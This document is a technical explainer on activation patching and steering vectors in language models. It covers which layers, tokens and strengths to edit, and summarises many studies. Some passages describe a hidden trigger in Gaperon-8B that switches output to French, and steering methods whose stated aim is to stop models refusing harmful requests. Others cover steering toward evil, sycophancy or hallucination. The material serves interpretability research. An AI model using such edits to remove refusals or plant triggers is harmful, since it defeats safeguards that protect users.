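The choice of base run also affects the apparent depth of the transfer. Restoring the final token after layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words replaced it. Kulumba and colleagues think noise gives the heads in the next few layers unusable input. By layer 7, the two kinds of replacement gave nearly the same result.

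Corrupting the final token's state at any layer stops the trigger from switching the output to French, but it can also make the output incoherent, because the same state contains what the model needs to continue the text. Replacing the earlier trigger tokens before layer 3 would leave more of that information intact, but it would require knowing which tokens form the trigger.

### Changing a rhyme before the line begins

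The edits to subjects and triggers are mainly meant to change the next token. An earlier token can also influence a word that the model won't write until several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with rhyming poems written by Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025).

Researchers trained a second network to describe a language model's MLP activity in terms of features, which are directions with a recognisable meaning. At the line break before the second line of a poem, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were already active. They could suppress the feature for one word and add the feature for another before the model wrote the line. This edit is closer to steering than to overwriting a whole state.

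Adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems made the model end the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the feature for "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. One of the lines presented as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% may include synonyms as well as exact matches.

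The edit also changed the words leading up to the ending. In another poem, suppressing "rabbit" replaced the earlier word "like" with a transition that suited "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found that the same intervention at other token positions did not change the line's ending.

The line break is the final token when the model generates the first word of the new line. It then becomes an earlier token, but the model can still attend to its edited states when generating each later word. An edit made just before the rhyme could change the last word, but the model would already have written "Illuminating the peaceful". Editing the line break lets the model write the rest of the line to fit the new ending.

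### Open models usually keep the rhyme at its source

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers have tested whether other models behave similarly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched whole states in the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They used pairs of base and source prompts whose first lines end with words from different rhyme families. After each edit, they checked whether the second line rhymed with the source prompt's word.

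In Gemma-3-27B, overwriting the rhyme word in the first line worked well in the early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30. Edits at the line break began to work at the same depth, and at layer 33 they produced the source prompt's rhyme 63% of the time. The confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 generated lines for each. Success rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

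Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 appear to move most of this information. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing all five gave the source rhyme in 46% of cases. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui changed only the rhyme word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and put only those outputs into an otherwise unedited run. This gave the source rhyme in 57% of cases, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state.

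No other model in the study made this transfer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, editing the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while editing the rhyme word reportedly worked throughout the network. But editing the rhyme word can't work at the output of the last block, because no attention remains to carry its state to later tokens. Either the sweep stops before that point or the edit affects more than one cell of the grid.

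In the largest model of each family, a linear classifier could find information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but in Qwen and Llama this information didn't control the rhyme. Later tokens in the second line probably used the rhyme word in the first line instead. Detecting the coming rhyme at the line break is therefore not enough reason to edit there.

*What's the plan?* (2026) gives broader evidence that such edits can affect later words. It applied steering vectors at selected positions in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In question answering, the model's activations at the end of the question can contain information about an answer such as "elephant", and this information can influence the choice of "an" before the noun. Steering changed both the planned answers and the words leading to them.

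How far ahead models normally plan is less certain. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) counts a representation as a plan only if it affects both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. By this standard, some models plan "accountant" before writing "an". In rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan much of the line around it. An edit that imposes a plan may therefore give the model more of a plan than it would have formed on its own.

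### How long does an earlier token stay useful?

The table compares the depths at which information leaves an earlier token in several experiments. The first three models have 32 layers each. The translation results come from Dumas and colleagues and the weekday results from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, both described in earlier sections.

| Model | Earlier token | Where and when its information moves |
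|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-8B | French trigger | To the final token, mainly in layers 3–7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Word to translate | To the final token, around layers 16–20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weekday | To the final token, around layer 18 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Rhyme word | To the line break, around layers 28–30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Rhyme word | No transfer of control to the line break found |

The right layer for an edit depends on when attention copies the token's information to other positions. An edit at layer 12 could still change the word to translate, but it would probably come too late for the first eight tokens of the trigger. Instruction keywords can also lose their influence on the output early, even before the final token starts to determine it.

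The cases support editing the earlier token at layers before attention has copied the relevant content to later tokens, or when the target is a fact or plan that several later tokens will use.

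## At which layer should a steering vector be added?

The best layer for a steering vector is often near the middle of the network, but it varies with the model, the behaviour and the prompt. In one small model, the last layers work better than the middle ones. Patching results don't determine the best layer for steering, because steering adds the same vector to the existing state for every prompt, whereas patching replaces the state.

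### How large is the push compared with the state?

A steering edit, $h' = h + \alpha v$, adds a vector to what the prompt has already put in $h$. If the state strongly favours "Rome", a vector for "Paris" has to outweigh that, whereas copying in the state from the Eiffel Tower prompt would replace it.

The effect of the vector depends on its length relative to the state's. Each attention step and each MLP rescales its input to a standard size, which shrinks the added vector by the same factor as the rest. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore measures strength as a ratio of lengths:

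$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

In practice, $\lVert h\rVert$ is the average length of unsteered states at the chosen layer. The table shows what happens to a push $\alpha v$ of length 8 if the states get longer with depth. The lengths are invented, and the angles are for a push perpendicular to the state.

| Edit after block | Length of the state | η for a push of length 8 | Change in the state's direction | Push needed for η = 0.2 |
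|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 39° | 2 |
| 15 | 40 | 0.2 | 11° | 8 |
| 30 | 200 | 0.04 | 2° | 40 |

A layer sweep that keeps both $v$ and $\alpha$ fixed would thus compare an edit that is large relative to the residual stream after block 5 with one that is relatively small after block 30. If the late edit failed, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the layer or the strength was the cause.

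State lengths in real models rise unevenly with depth. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that state lengths in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grow quickly in the early layers, level off in the middle and rise steeply near the output. Researchers usually compute a new vector for each layer, and its length also changes with depth, so they have to measure the ratio between the two lengths at every layer.

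Increasing $\alpha$ until the behaviour changes isn't a safe remedy. In Raj's experiments, steering raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia text by 6.6% on average. The damage grew with η, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across 56 steering settings.

### What later blocks do to the push

Suppose we add $\alpha v$ after block $l$. After the next block, the steered state differs from the unsteered one by

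$$\Delta^{l+1} = \alpha v + \Delta\mathrm{Attn}^{l+1} + \Delta\mathrm{MLP}^{l+1},$$

where the last two terms are the changes that the push causes in the block's own outputs. The original $\alpha v$ stays in the sum, but the state grows around it. With the lengths in the table, it amounts to 4% of the state after block 30, whether it went in after block 5, 15 or 30. An early vector can have a larger effect than a late one only by changing what the blocks in between write.

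Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured these changes for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of computing them from example texts. Starting with a vector of zeros at one layer, they let the model solve problems and adjusted the vector to make correct answers more likely, keeping the model's weights fixed. They repeated this for each of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

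They compared the shift that the steering vector causes at each token with the average shift over the dataset. One layer after the edit, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8 in the Qwen model, so nearly every token had moved in roughly the same direction. Over the following layers the directions varied more, though the similarity stayed above 0.3, and near the output they became more alike again.

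Within a few layers, the shift caused by an early steering vector is almost perpendicular to the vector that training finds at the later layer. Yet by the output of the last block, the average shifts from edits at different layers have similarities of at least 0.75. The exception is the vector trained at the last layer, whose similarity to the others is only about 0.21. The later blocks evidently convert different edits into a similar final change, which an edit after the last block doesn't reproduce.

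Sinii and colleagues also traced what the last block of the Qwen model does with a vector from the layer before it. When they let the vector skip the whole block, its benefit fell to about that of a last-layer vector. When it skipped only the attention step, more than half of the benefit remained, so the MLP does much of the work. Most of the rest came through the values of a single attention head, without any change in where the head attends. The reason is that the experiment adds the same vector at every token and attention weights sum to one. Leaving rescaling aside,

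$$\sum_{j} a_{Nj}\,W_{OV}\,(h_j+\alpha v) = \sum_{j} a_{Nj}\,W_{OV}\,h_j + \alpha\,W_{OV}\,v.$$

The head therefore adds the same extra vector, $\alpha W_{OV}v$, whichever tokens it attends to. In Llama, the steering vector kept about 70% of its benefit without the attention step, and no single head accounted for the rest.

### After the last block, steering only changes token scores

Apart from the rescaling by Norm, steering after the last block only adds $\alpha W_U v$ to the logits, and this shift is the same for every prompt. Suppose that one unit of $v$ raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.3 and lowers that of "Rome" by 0.2. With $\alpha = 4$, the logit of "Paris" rises by 4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2 relative to that of "Rome", whether or not the prompt is about Rome. The model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris" only if "Rome" was ahead by less than 2.

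How much the same shift in score changes an option's probability depends on where that probability starts. If the model was undecided between two words, the shift raises one of them from 50% to 88%, but it raises an option at 0.03% to only about 0.22%. A last-layer vector therefore has the most effect where several continuations are already plausible.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a steering vector added at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Sinii and colleagues multiplied the vector by the output matrix and found that "To" scored highest of all tokens. The largest increases in probability were also for "To", mainly as the first word of the answer. When they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10–11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. One word may help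 this much because an answer that begins with "To" probably goes on to set out a method.

The effect is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. The vector favoured "Step" but didn't point clearly toward any single token. When the model always chose its most probable next token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector is still applied after the first word and disturbs the scores at every later one.

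Vectors trained at most other layers also improved accuracy, often by similar amounts, so these experiments don't show a peak in the middle. When the models sampled their answers at random, no single-layer vector matched a set of vectors trained together at all layers. In the Qwen model, vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at the surrounding layers. Sinii and colleagues traced this to the rescaling step at the input of layer 25, so a local feature of the architecture can make a vector less effective at a depth that would otherwise work well.

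### The best layer depends on the model

Most steering vectors come from contrasting examples instead of training. In contrastive activation addition, a researcher gives the model many questions, each with an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The vector for a layer is the average difference between the two states:

$$v^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{l}_{i,+}-h^{l}_{i,-}\right)$$

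Raj tested such vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and a preference for immediate rewards, and searched for the best layer at which to add the vectors.

1. Add the vector at every layer in turn with strengths +1 and −1, and measure how far apart the two results are on multiple-choice questions.
2. Take the nine layers around the one with the largest difference.
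3. Test eight strengths between −2 and 2 at each of these layers.
4. Choose the layer with the largest combined gain from strengthening and weakening the behaviour.

Raj numbers the layers from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers for the seven behaviours | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
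| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Within a model, different behaviours need edits at similar depths. Depths differ more between models, and using Llama's setting of 0.4 on Qwen would place the edit about seven layers too early. The settings worked almost as well on new questions, raising the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the gains depend on the vector's direction.

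Steering at a layer that works well for the behaviour can still reduce the model's general accuracy. After choosing the layer, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while lowering accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a set limit. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 55 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had a usable strength, but only 40 of these passed on new questions for both the behaviour and the benchmarks. With a limit of 1 point, 9 of 24 passed. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on arithmetic word problems, which weren't among the three benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average, though this test had only 64 questions.

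Raj chose each layer only for its effect on the behaviour, so the search may have passed over a layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage. Raj also chose the layers using multiple-choice tests. In free text, steering changed sycophancy in the intended directions, but steering either toward or away from hallucination slightly increased it.

For some models and methods, a search over layers may find nothing useful. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated earlier steering experiments on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector, and both fit the formula

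$$h^l \leftarrow \alpha h^l + \lambda v.$$

Here $\alpha$ multiplies the old state and $\lambda$ is the strength of the vector. Function vectors are added to the state ($\alpha = 1$), while task vectors overwrite it ($\alpha = 0$). Da Silva and colleagues tested every layer of each model on 11 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. They also tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 64, because function vectors can be short compared with the state.

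The results varied widely, and several model families showed no improvement or got worse even after this tuning. For example, function vectors were unreliable in Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The original studies had used only a few models, so their success at a middle layer is weak evidence that another model has any layer where steering works well.

### The best layer can also depend on the prompt

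Even for a single model and behaviour, the layer that works best on average may work poorly for a particular question. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) proved that this can happen in *Where to Steer* by constructing a tiny network with four possible inputs, two of which need steering at one layer and two at the next.

For example, suppose an MLP neuron outputs $\max(0, 2x)$, and we can add 1 to either its input or its output.

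| Prompt | Input $x$ | Output without steering | Output after adding 1 to the input | Output after adding 1 to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The earlier edit is twice as effective for prompt A but has no effect for prompt B, where the neuron is switched off.

Gadgil and colleagues then looked for the same variation in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about opinions and behaviour. They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted the log-probability of the target answer minus that of its opposite against strength, and fitted a straight line. They call the slope "steerability", and a steeper line means the same increase in strength has a larger effect.

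The baseline used one fixed layer for each behaviour, chosen by a sweep over all layers. Steering each question at its own best layer instead raised steerability by 55% on average in Llama and by 86% in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. These gains are an upper limit, because they require knowing each question's best layer in advance, and the best of 32 or 40 layers can never be worse than the fixed one.

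In real use, the layer has to be predicted. Gadgil and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Sweep all layers for each training question and record the best one.
2. Turn the question into a vector with an existing text-embedding model.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the best layer from that vector.
4. For a new prompt, add the steering vector at the predicted layer.

They report that this consistently worked better than the fixed layer, including on prompts unlike those in training. Training the network takes less than a minute, and using it adds less than a second per new prompt. The method still requires running the full sweep.

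### Choosing a layer from the spread of the examples

In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) try to find good layers without test runs of the steered model. They use only the states that a researcher must collect anyway to compute the vector.

1. At each layer, record the states for about 700 pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without.
2. Put every coordinate of these states on a common scale.
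3. Subtract the states within each pair. Each pair then gives one point in space, and the average of the points is the steering direction on this scale.
4. Connect all the points by the shortest possible network of straight lines and add up the lengths of the lines. The total is the layer's score.
5. Steer at the layer or layers with the highest scores, using the ordinary vector.

Suppose three pairs give the points (4, −1), (4, 0) and (4, 1) at one layer and (4, −3), (4, 0) and (4, 3) at another. The average is (4, 0) at both layers, but the network's length is 2 at the first and 6 at the second, so TopoSteer chooses the second layer, where the points are further apart. This is surprising, since an average usually represents its examples better when they are close together. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more variation between examples raises their score and lowers a common measure of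 how well the two groups separate. The proof doesn't show that steering works better where the score is high, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

The tests of TopoSteer covered six behaviours in five models. The main comparison method, LayerNavigator, scores a layer by how well the two groups separate along the steering direction and how closely the individual differences line up with it. The table gives the average probability of the target answer, in percent, when each method chose a single layer. "Equal lengths" is a variant of TopoSteer that rescales all the differences to the same length before scoring. The random method chose only from the middle third of the layers.

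| Model | No steering | Random middle layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

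TopoSteer gains 1.4 percentage points on average over a random middle layer. The equal-lengths variant gains 2.6 points, mostly because of Qwen2.5 3B. Without that model, its lead over LayerNavigator shrinks to about 0.1 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also steered at two or three layers at once, which gives 15 comparisons between TopoSteer and LayerNavigator. They count 10 wins for TopoSteer, but they use the better of its two variants in each comparison, and a user without test results can't know which variant that will be. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one.

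The experiments don't include a plain sweep that tries each layer and keeps the best. The nearest substitute is W2S-Multi, which tests candidate layers on labelled questions and then chooses several layers for each prompt. It averaged 81.3%, compared with TopoSteer's 78.9%, but took 15.9 minutes for all six behaviours instead of 8.4. If labelled questions are available, the higher average seems worth the extra time.

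For Qwen2.5 3B, the equal-lengths variant chose layer 35, the last of the model's 36 layers, for all six behaviours. If the vector is added at that layer's output, its effect on the "Yes" score is the same for every question, apart from rescaling, and so is its effect on the "No" score. But "Yes" was the target answer in half of the examples and "No" in the other half. If the test questions are similarly balanced, the improvement must come from something common to all of them, such as correcting a general lean toward one answer. The published results don't show whether the vector did this or made the model more conscientious or self-aware.

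### Choosing the layers where two groups have opposite signs

Dang and Ngo select layers by a simpler rule and usually edit several together. They use 416 harmful and 416 harmless requests as the two groups of examples.

1. At each layer, average the states for each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives one candidate direction per layer.
2. Keep the candidate that is most similar to the others on average.
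3. At each layer, measure how far each group's average state points along that direction.
4. Select the layer if one number is positive and the other negative.
5. At the selected layers, rotate the state toward or away from the direction, and leave the other layers alone.

For example, the rule selects a layer where the groups score 0.1 and −0.1 but rejects one where they score 9 and 1, even though the groups are much further apart in the second layer. The rule depends on where the scores fall relative to zero as well as on how well the layer separates the groups.

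Unlike addition, rotation changes the state's direction but not its length, so it avoids the problem of a vector that is too long for one layer and too short for another.

The main experiments tested whether the method could stop models from refusing requests, and it was usually at least as effective as competing methods. It also did much less damage to the models' other abilities. On 100 arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5 3B scored 88% both with and without the edit, while ordinary vector addition and an earlier rotation method reduced its score to 0%. The method lowered a few other scores, including Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on the same problems, which fell from 78% to 72%.

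These results don't show that the opposite-sign rule finds better layers than a sweep would. The competing rotation methods edit every layer, so the results only compare editing some layers with editing all of them, and the earlier rotation method also distorts the length of the state. Dang and Ngo report that removing either the layer rule or the length-preserving rotation sharply reduces performance, which suggests that editing every layer is harmful. A comparison with the best single layer would show whether the rule itself is useful.

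### Why do middle layers often work best?

The state grows longer with depth, so using the same strength at every layer could produce a peak on its own. Raj's study tested this explanation by fixing the relative strength η at 0.2 at seven depths in all four models and measuring how much steering one behaviour changed the others. The average change was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, so unequal relative strength can't be the whole explanation. However, the test measured side effects on other behaviours and used a different set of vectors at each depth, so the results don't show whether the middle layers respond more strongly or yield better vectors.

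A vector may also depend on later blocks to turn it into a useful change. Experiments by Sinii and colleagues support this for the end of the network, where a vector lost much of its benefit when it skipped the final block. The experiments don't explain why steering would work best in the middle layers, since trained vectors worked about equally well at many depths.

Another common explanation is that a model represents the behaviour most clearly in its middle layers. Dang and Ngo found that harmful and harmless requests overlap in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separate in the middle layers and stay separated, though less strongly, in the late layers. This is a correlation, and the tests by Nguyen and colleagues are evidence against using separation to choose a steering layer. Choosing a layer by separation alone gave an average of 76.5%, no better than a random middle layer. For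 conscientiousness in Qwen2.5 3B, separation and LayerNavigator both selected layers 21–23, and steering there lowered the probability of the target answer from 69% to about 51%. Steering at layers 33–35 raised it to 85%.

The peak may instead come from how researchers usually make the vectors. An average difference between examples might capture a behaviour well only at some layers, while training can find a useful vector at nearly any layer. This would explain why Raj found a narrow range of good layers and Sinii and colleagues found a broad one, but it is conjecture, because the two studies used different tasks and models. Training a vector for each of Raj's behaviours at every layer would test it. If the trained vectors worked equally well at every layer, the peak would come from the averaging method.

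The range of best layers for Llama 3.1 8B also ends near the crossover layer identified by patching on arithmetic in the same model family. A vector added before that layer could influence what information from the prompt reaches the final token. Raj did not run a patching sweep on the same questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

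## Which tokens should a steering vector be added to?

Adding a steering vector only at the final prompt token can influence a whole answer, and often damages the model's other abilities less than adding it at every token. Some behaviours respond better when the vector is added at many tokens, with the strength set separately for each.

Researchers usually choose one of four sets of tokens:

- the final prompt token
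- all prompt tokens
- all generated tokens
- all prompt and generated tokens

The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final prompt token, so an edit that starts at the first generated token comes too late to change that word. If the edit is applied only to the prompt, the model writes its answer without further edits. Steering the generated tokens adds the vector again at every step, even when the model is only writing a word like "the".

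### How one edit can affect the whole answer

A model writes an answer by predicting one token, appending it to the text and repeating. At every step, each attention head uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so software stores them in a key-value cache and runs only the newest token through the blocks.

Suppose we add a vector to the final prompt token after block 15 of a 32-block model. That token's keys and values in blocks 1 to 15 stay the same, because the model computes them from states before the edit. In blocks 16 to 32, the model computes them from altered states and stores the results. Every generated token can attend to these altered entries, so the edit continues to have an effect even though we add the vector only once. Generated tokens can also pass the change on through their own keys and values.

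The cache saves time without changing the result, provided that a program without a cache repeats the edit at the same position each time it recomputes the text. But code that always edits "the last token" can have different effects with and without a cache. Without a cache, the edit moves to the newest token at each step and disappears from the earlier ones. With a cache, each step leaves behind another altered entry.

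An edit after the last block leaves no altered keys or values, so it can affect later words only by changing the next one.

The generated text also carries the effect forward. In an example from *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a user asks how to synthesise a dangerous drug. After an edit to the final prompt token alone, the model begins with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. The altered cache may keep pushing it toward refusal, but an answer that begins with "Sorry" would probably become a refusal anyway. Zhu and Zhu note that their experiments don't separate these explanations. A researcher could test them by restoring the unedited cache after "Sorry" and letting the model continue.

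### Fewer tokens need a stronger push

Attention weights give a rough idea of how strong an edit has to be. Suppose we add $\alpha v$ at a set of tokens $S$, and a later token $i$ attends to them with weights $a_{ij}$. If the weights stay the same, the head's output at $i$ changes by

$$\alpha \Big(\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}\Big) W_{OV}\, v.$$

When $S$ includes every visible token, the sum is 1. If we steer only one token and it receives a weight of 0.05, the vector has to be 20 times as strong for the same effect.

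Zhu and Zhu derived this rule and tested it in OLMo 3 7B. They compared steering 128 tokens at a low strength with steering one token at various higher strengths. The rule's predicted strength gave the closest match in attention output, averaged over 100 examples. But attention weights differ between heads and between later tokens, so no single strength can match the output for every head and later token.

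Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, compared all four sets of tokens in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. They tried to make the models bring each of 100 concepts, such as C++ syntax, into answers to unrelated questions. For each set of tokens, they used the lowest strength at which most answers began to turn into nonsense as the upper end of their range of strengths.

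| Tokens edited | Largest strength, Gemma | Largest strength, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are experimental settings, not recommendations. A useful strength would have to be lower, and it would depend on the length of the vector.

The models tolerated a push 17 to 27 times as strong at one token as at all tokens, which fits the idea that a single edit gets diluted. But the number of edited tokens can't fully explain the difference, because the limit was as high for all generated tokens as for the final prompt token. One possible reason is that the prompt includes the first token, which models depend on heavily in attention knockout experiments. Another is that the answers had at most 32 tokens, and steering every generated token might break a longer answer at a much lower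 strength.

A second language model labeled each answer as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. As the steering strength increased, the share of answers related to the concept rose to a peak and then fell, while the share of corrupted answers kept rising. Gao and colleagues also split each steering vector into two parts, one along the direction from the prompt's ordinary state to its state when the prompt explicitly asks for the concept, and one perpendicular to that direction. Keeping more of the perpendicular part made both the concept and the corruption appear at lower strengths.

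They report this trade-off for all four sets of tokens. They designed the comparison to test their theory in each setting, so it doesn't establish which set works best.

### The case for steering one token

Adding an instruction to a prompt affects the model's answer. Zhu and Zhu proved that an edit to one existing token can do the same under restricted conditions.

For example, suppose an attention head gives the final prompt token a weight of 2 before normalisation, and that token's value is the number 1. All other tokens together have a weight of 7 and a value of 0. Adding an instruction token with weight 1 and value 4 makes the head's output

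$$\frac{7 \times 0 + 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 4}{7 + 2 + 1} = 0.6.$$

Without the instruction token, we get the same output by changing the final prompt token's weight to 3 and its value to 2, since $3 \times 2 / 10 = 0.6$. One edited token can replace both the original token and the instruction token.

The theorem requires a direction in the state that changes how much attention the token receives without changing its value vector. It covers only one head in one layer, with all other states held fixed. The edit is exact for one particular later token and for others whose queries differ from that token's in suitable ways. For the rest, the possible error grows with the distance between their queries and those for which the edit is exact. Different heads may also need incompatible edits. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model will behave as if it had received an instruction, or that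 an ordinary steering vector is the right edit.

The case for steering one token depends more on the experiments with Prefix Steering. In this method, Zhu and Zhu add an ordinary steering vector at the final prompt token and sometimes at the next few tokens, but not at later ones. They tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks required safe, positive or polite answers, and two required a particular format for the final answer to a maths problem.

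For each model and task, they tried nine layers and four strengths on a small set of examples. Among the combinations that kept at least 80% of the model's score on a general test, they chose the one that gave the most control over the behaviour. Steering only one or five tokens often gave much of the control of steering every token, and did less damage to the general score. Steering one token usually preserved more of that score than steering five, but gave less control. In some cases, steering every token still gave the most control.

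Prompting with instructions worked well for positive and polite answers and for putting the final answer in a box, but steering worked better for safety and for plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency.

The four strengths were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a state. These tenfold steps may have missed the best strength for steering every token, where a small increase can do a lot of damage. At the highest strength, adding a steering vector perpendicular to the state gives a result within about 6° of the steering vector. This nearly overwrites the state's direction, so adding a vector that strong to one token may be similar to patching.

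### The case for a different strength at each token

An instruction in the prompt affects some tokens of the answer more than others. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this in three steps in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026).

1. Let the model write an answer under an instruction, for instance to flatter the user.
2. Run the same answer through the model again, with the instruction removed from the prompt.
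3. At each token of the answer, subtract the second state from the first.

The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A steering vector with a constant strength can't reproduce this pattern at the layer where it is added. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a small function that sets the strength from the token's own state:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha \max(0,\; w^\top h_i + b)\, z$$

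Here $z$ is the steering vector, and training determines $z$, $w$ and $b$. If $w^\top h_i + b$ is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the edit adds $2\alpha z$ at the first token and nothing at the second.

The table shows how strongly the models expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale from 0 to 100. All methods steered at one layer, and the researchers adjusted each method's strength until the answers scored 80 out of 100 for coherence. They trained the vectors in the last two columns to reproduce the states that an instruction produces in the model.

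| Model | Average difference, constant strength | Trained vector, constant strength | Trained vector, token-specific strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.1 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 71.6 | 83.3 |

The token-specific strengths added about 10 to 12 points. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered at all layers, the advantage mostly disappeared, and the constant version was slightly better in Llama 3.2 3B. Later layers can apparently redistribute the effect of a constant-strength edit to the tokens where it matters. There was also no substantial difference between editing both the question and the answer and editing only the answer.

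The gain was much larger for instructions about format. With a trained vector at one layer, constant steering produced the required format in 11–19% of cases across four models, while token-specific steering did so in 55–66%. This may be because many format rules matter only at certain points in an answer, such as the start of a new section. Still, in three of the four models, an ordinary instruction did better than token-specific steering at one layer.

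On a broader test with 500 concepts, the effect of varying the steering strength by token depended on the training method. When training targeted the right output, token-specific strengths raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.633 to 0.667 out of 2. When training targeted the right internal states, the score was 0.903 with constant strength and 0.900 with token-specific strengths.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) also varies the strength by token, but bases it on the behaviour to be prevented. The method, DSAS, trains a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. For each token, the classifier gives a number $g$ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the token looks toxic and close to 0 if it looks neutral. DSAS then adds $g\lambda v$ instead of $\lambda v$.

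The next table gives the toxicity of the models' answers in percent. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 3%.

| Model | No steering | Constant strength | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
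| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

For example, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from the topic of bananas and gave it the beginning of a story about an old man in a forest. Constant steering made the model write about program code. With DSAS, it continued the story, even at twice the overall strength.

DSAS trains its classifier on the average state of a whole sentence but applies it to individual tokens, so it may misclassify words that are toxic only in context. These experiments also edited the attention output. In a standard block, adding a vector there is the same as adding it to the residual stream just before the MLP, but the classifier receives only the attention output, not the whole residual stream.

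### The vector can come from a different token

Researchers can extract a steering vector from one token and add it to different ones. Gao and colleagues, for example, took all their vectors from the final prompt token, regardless of which tokens they edited.

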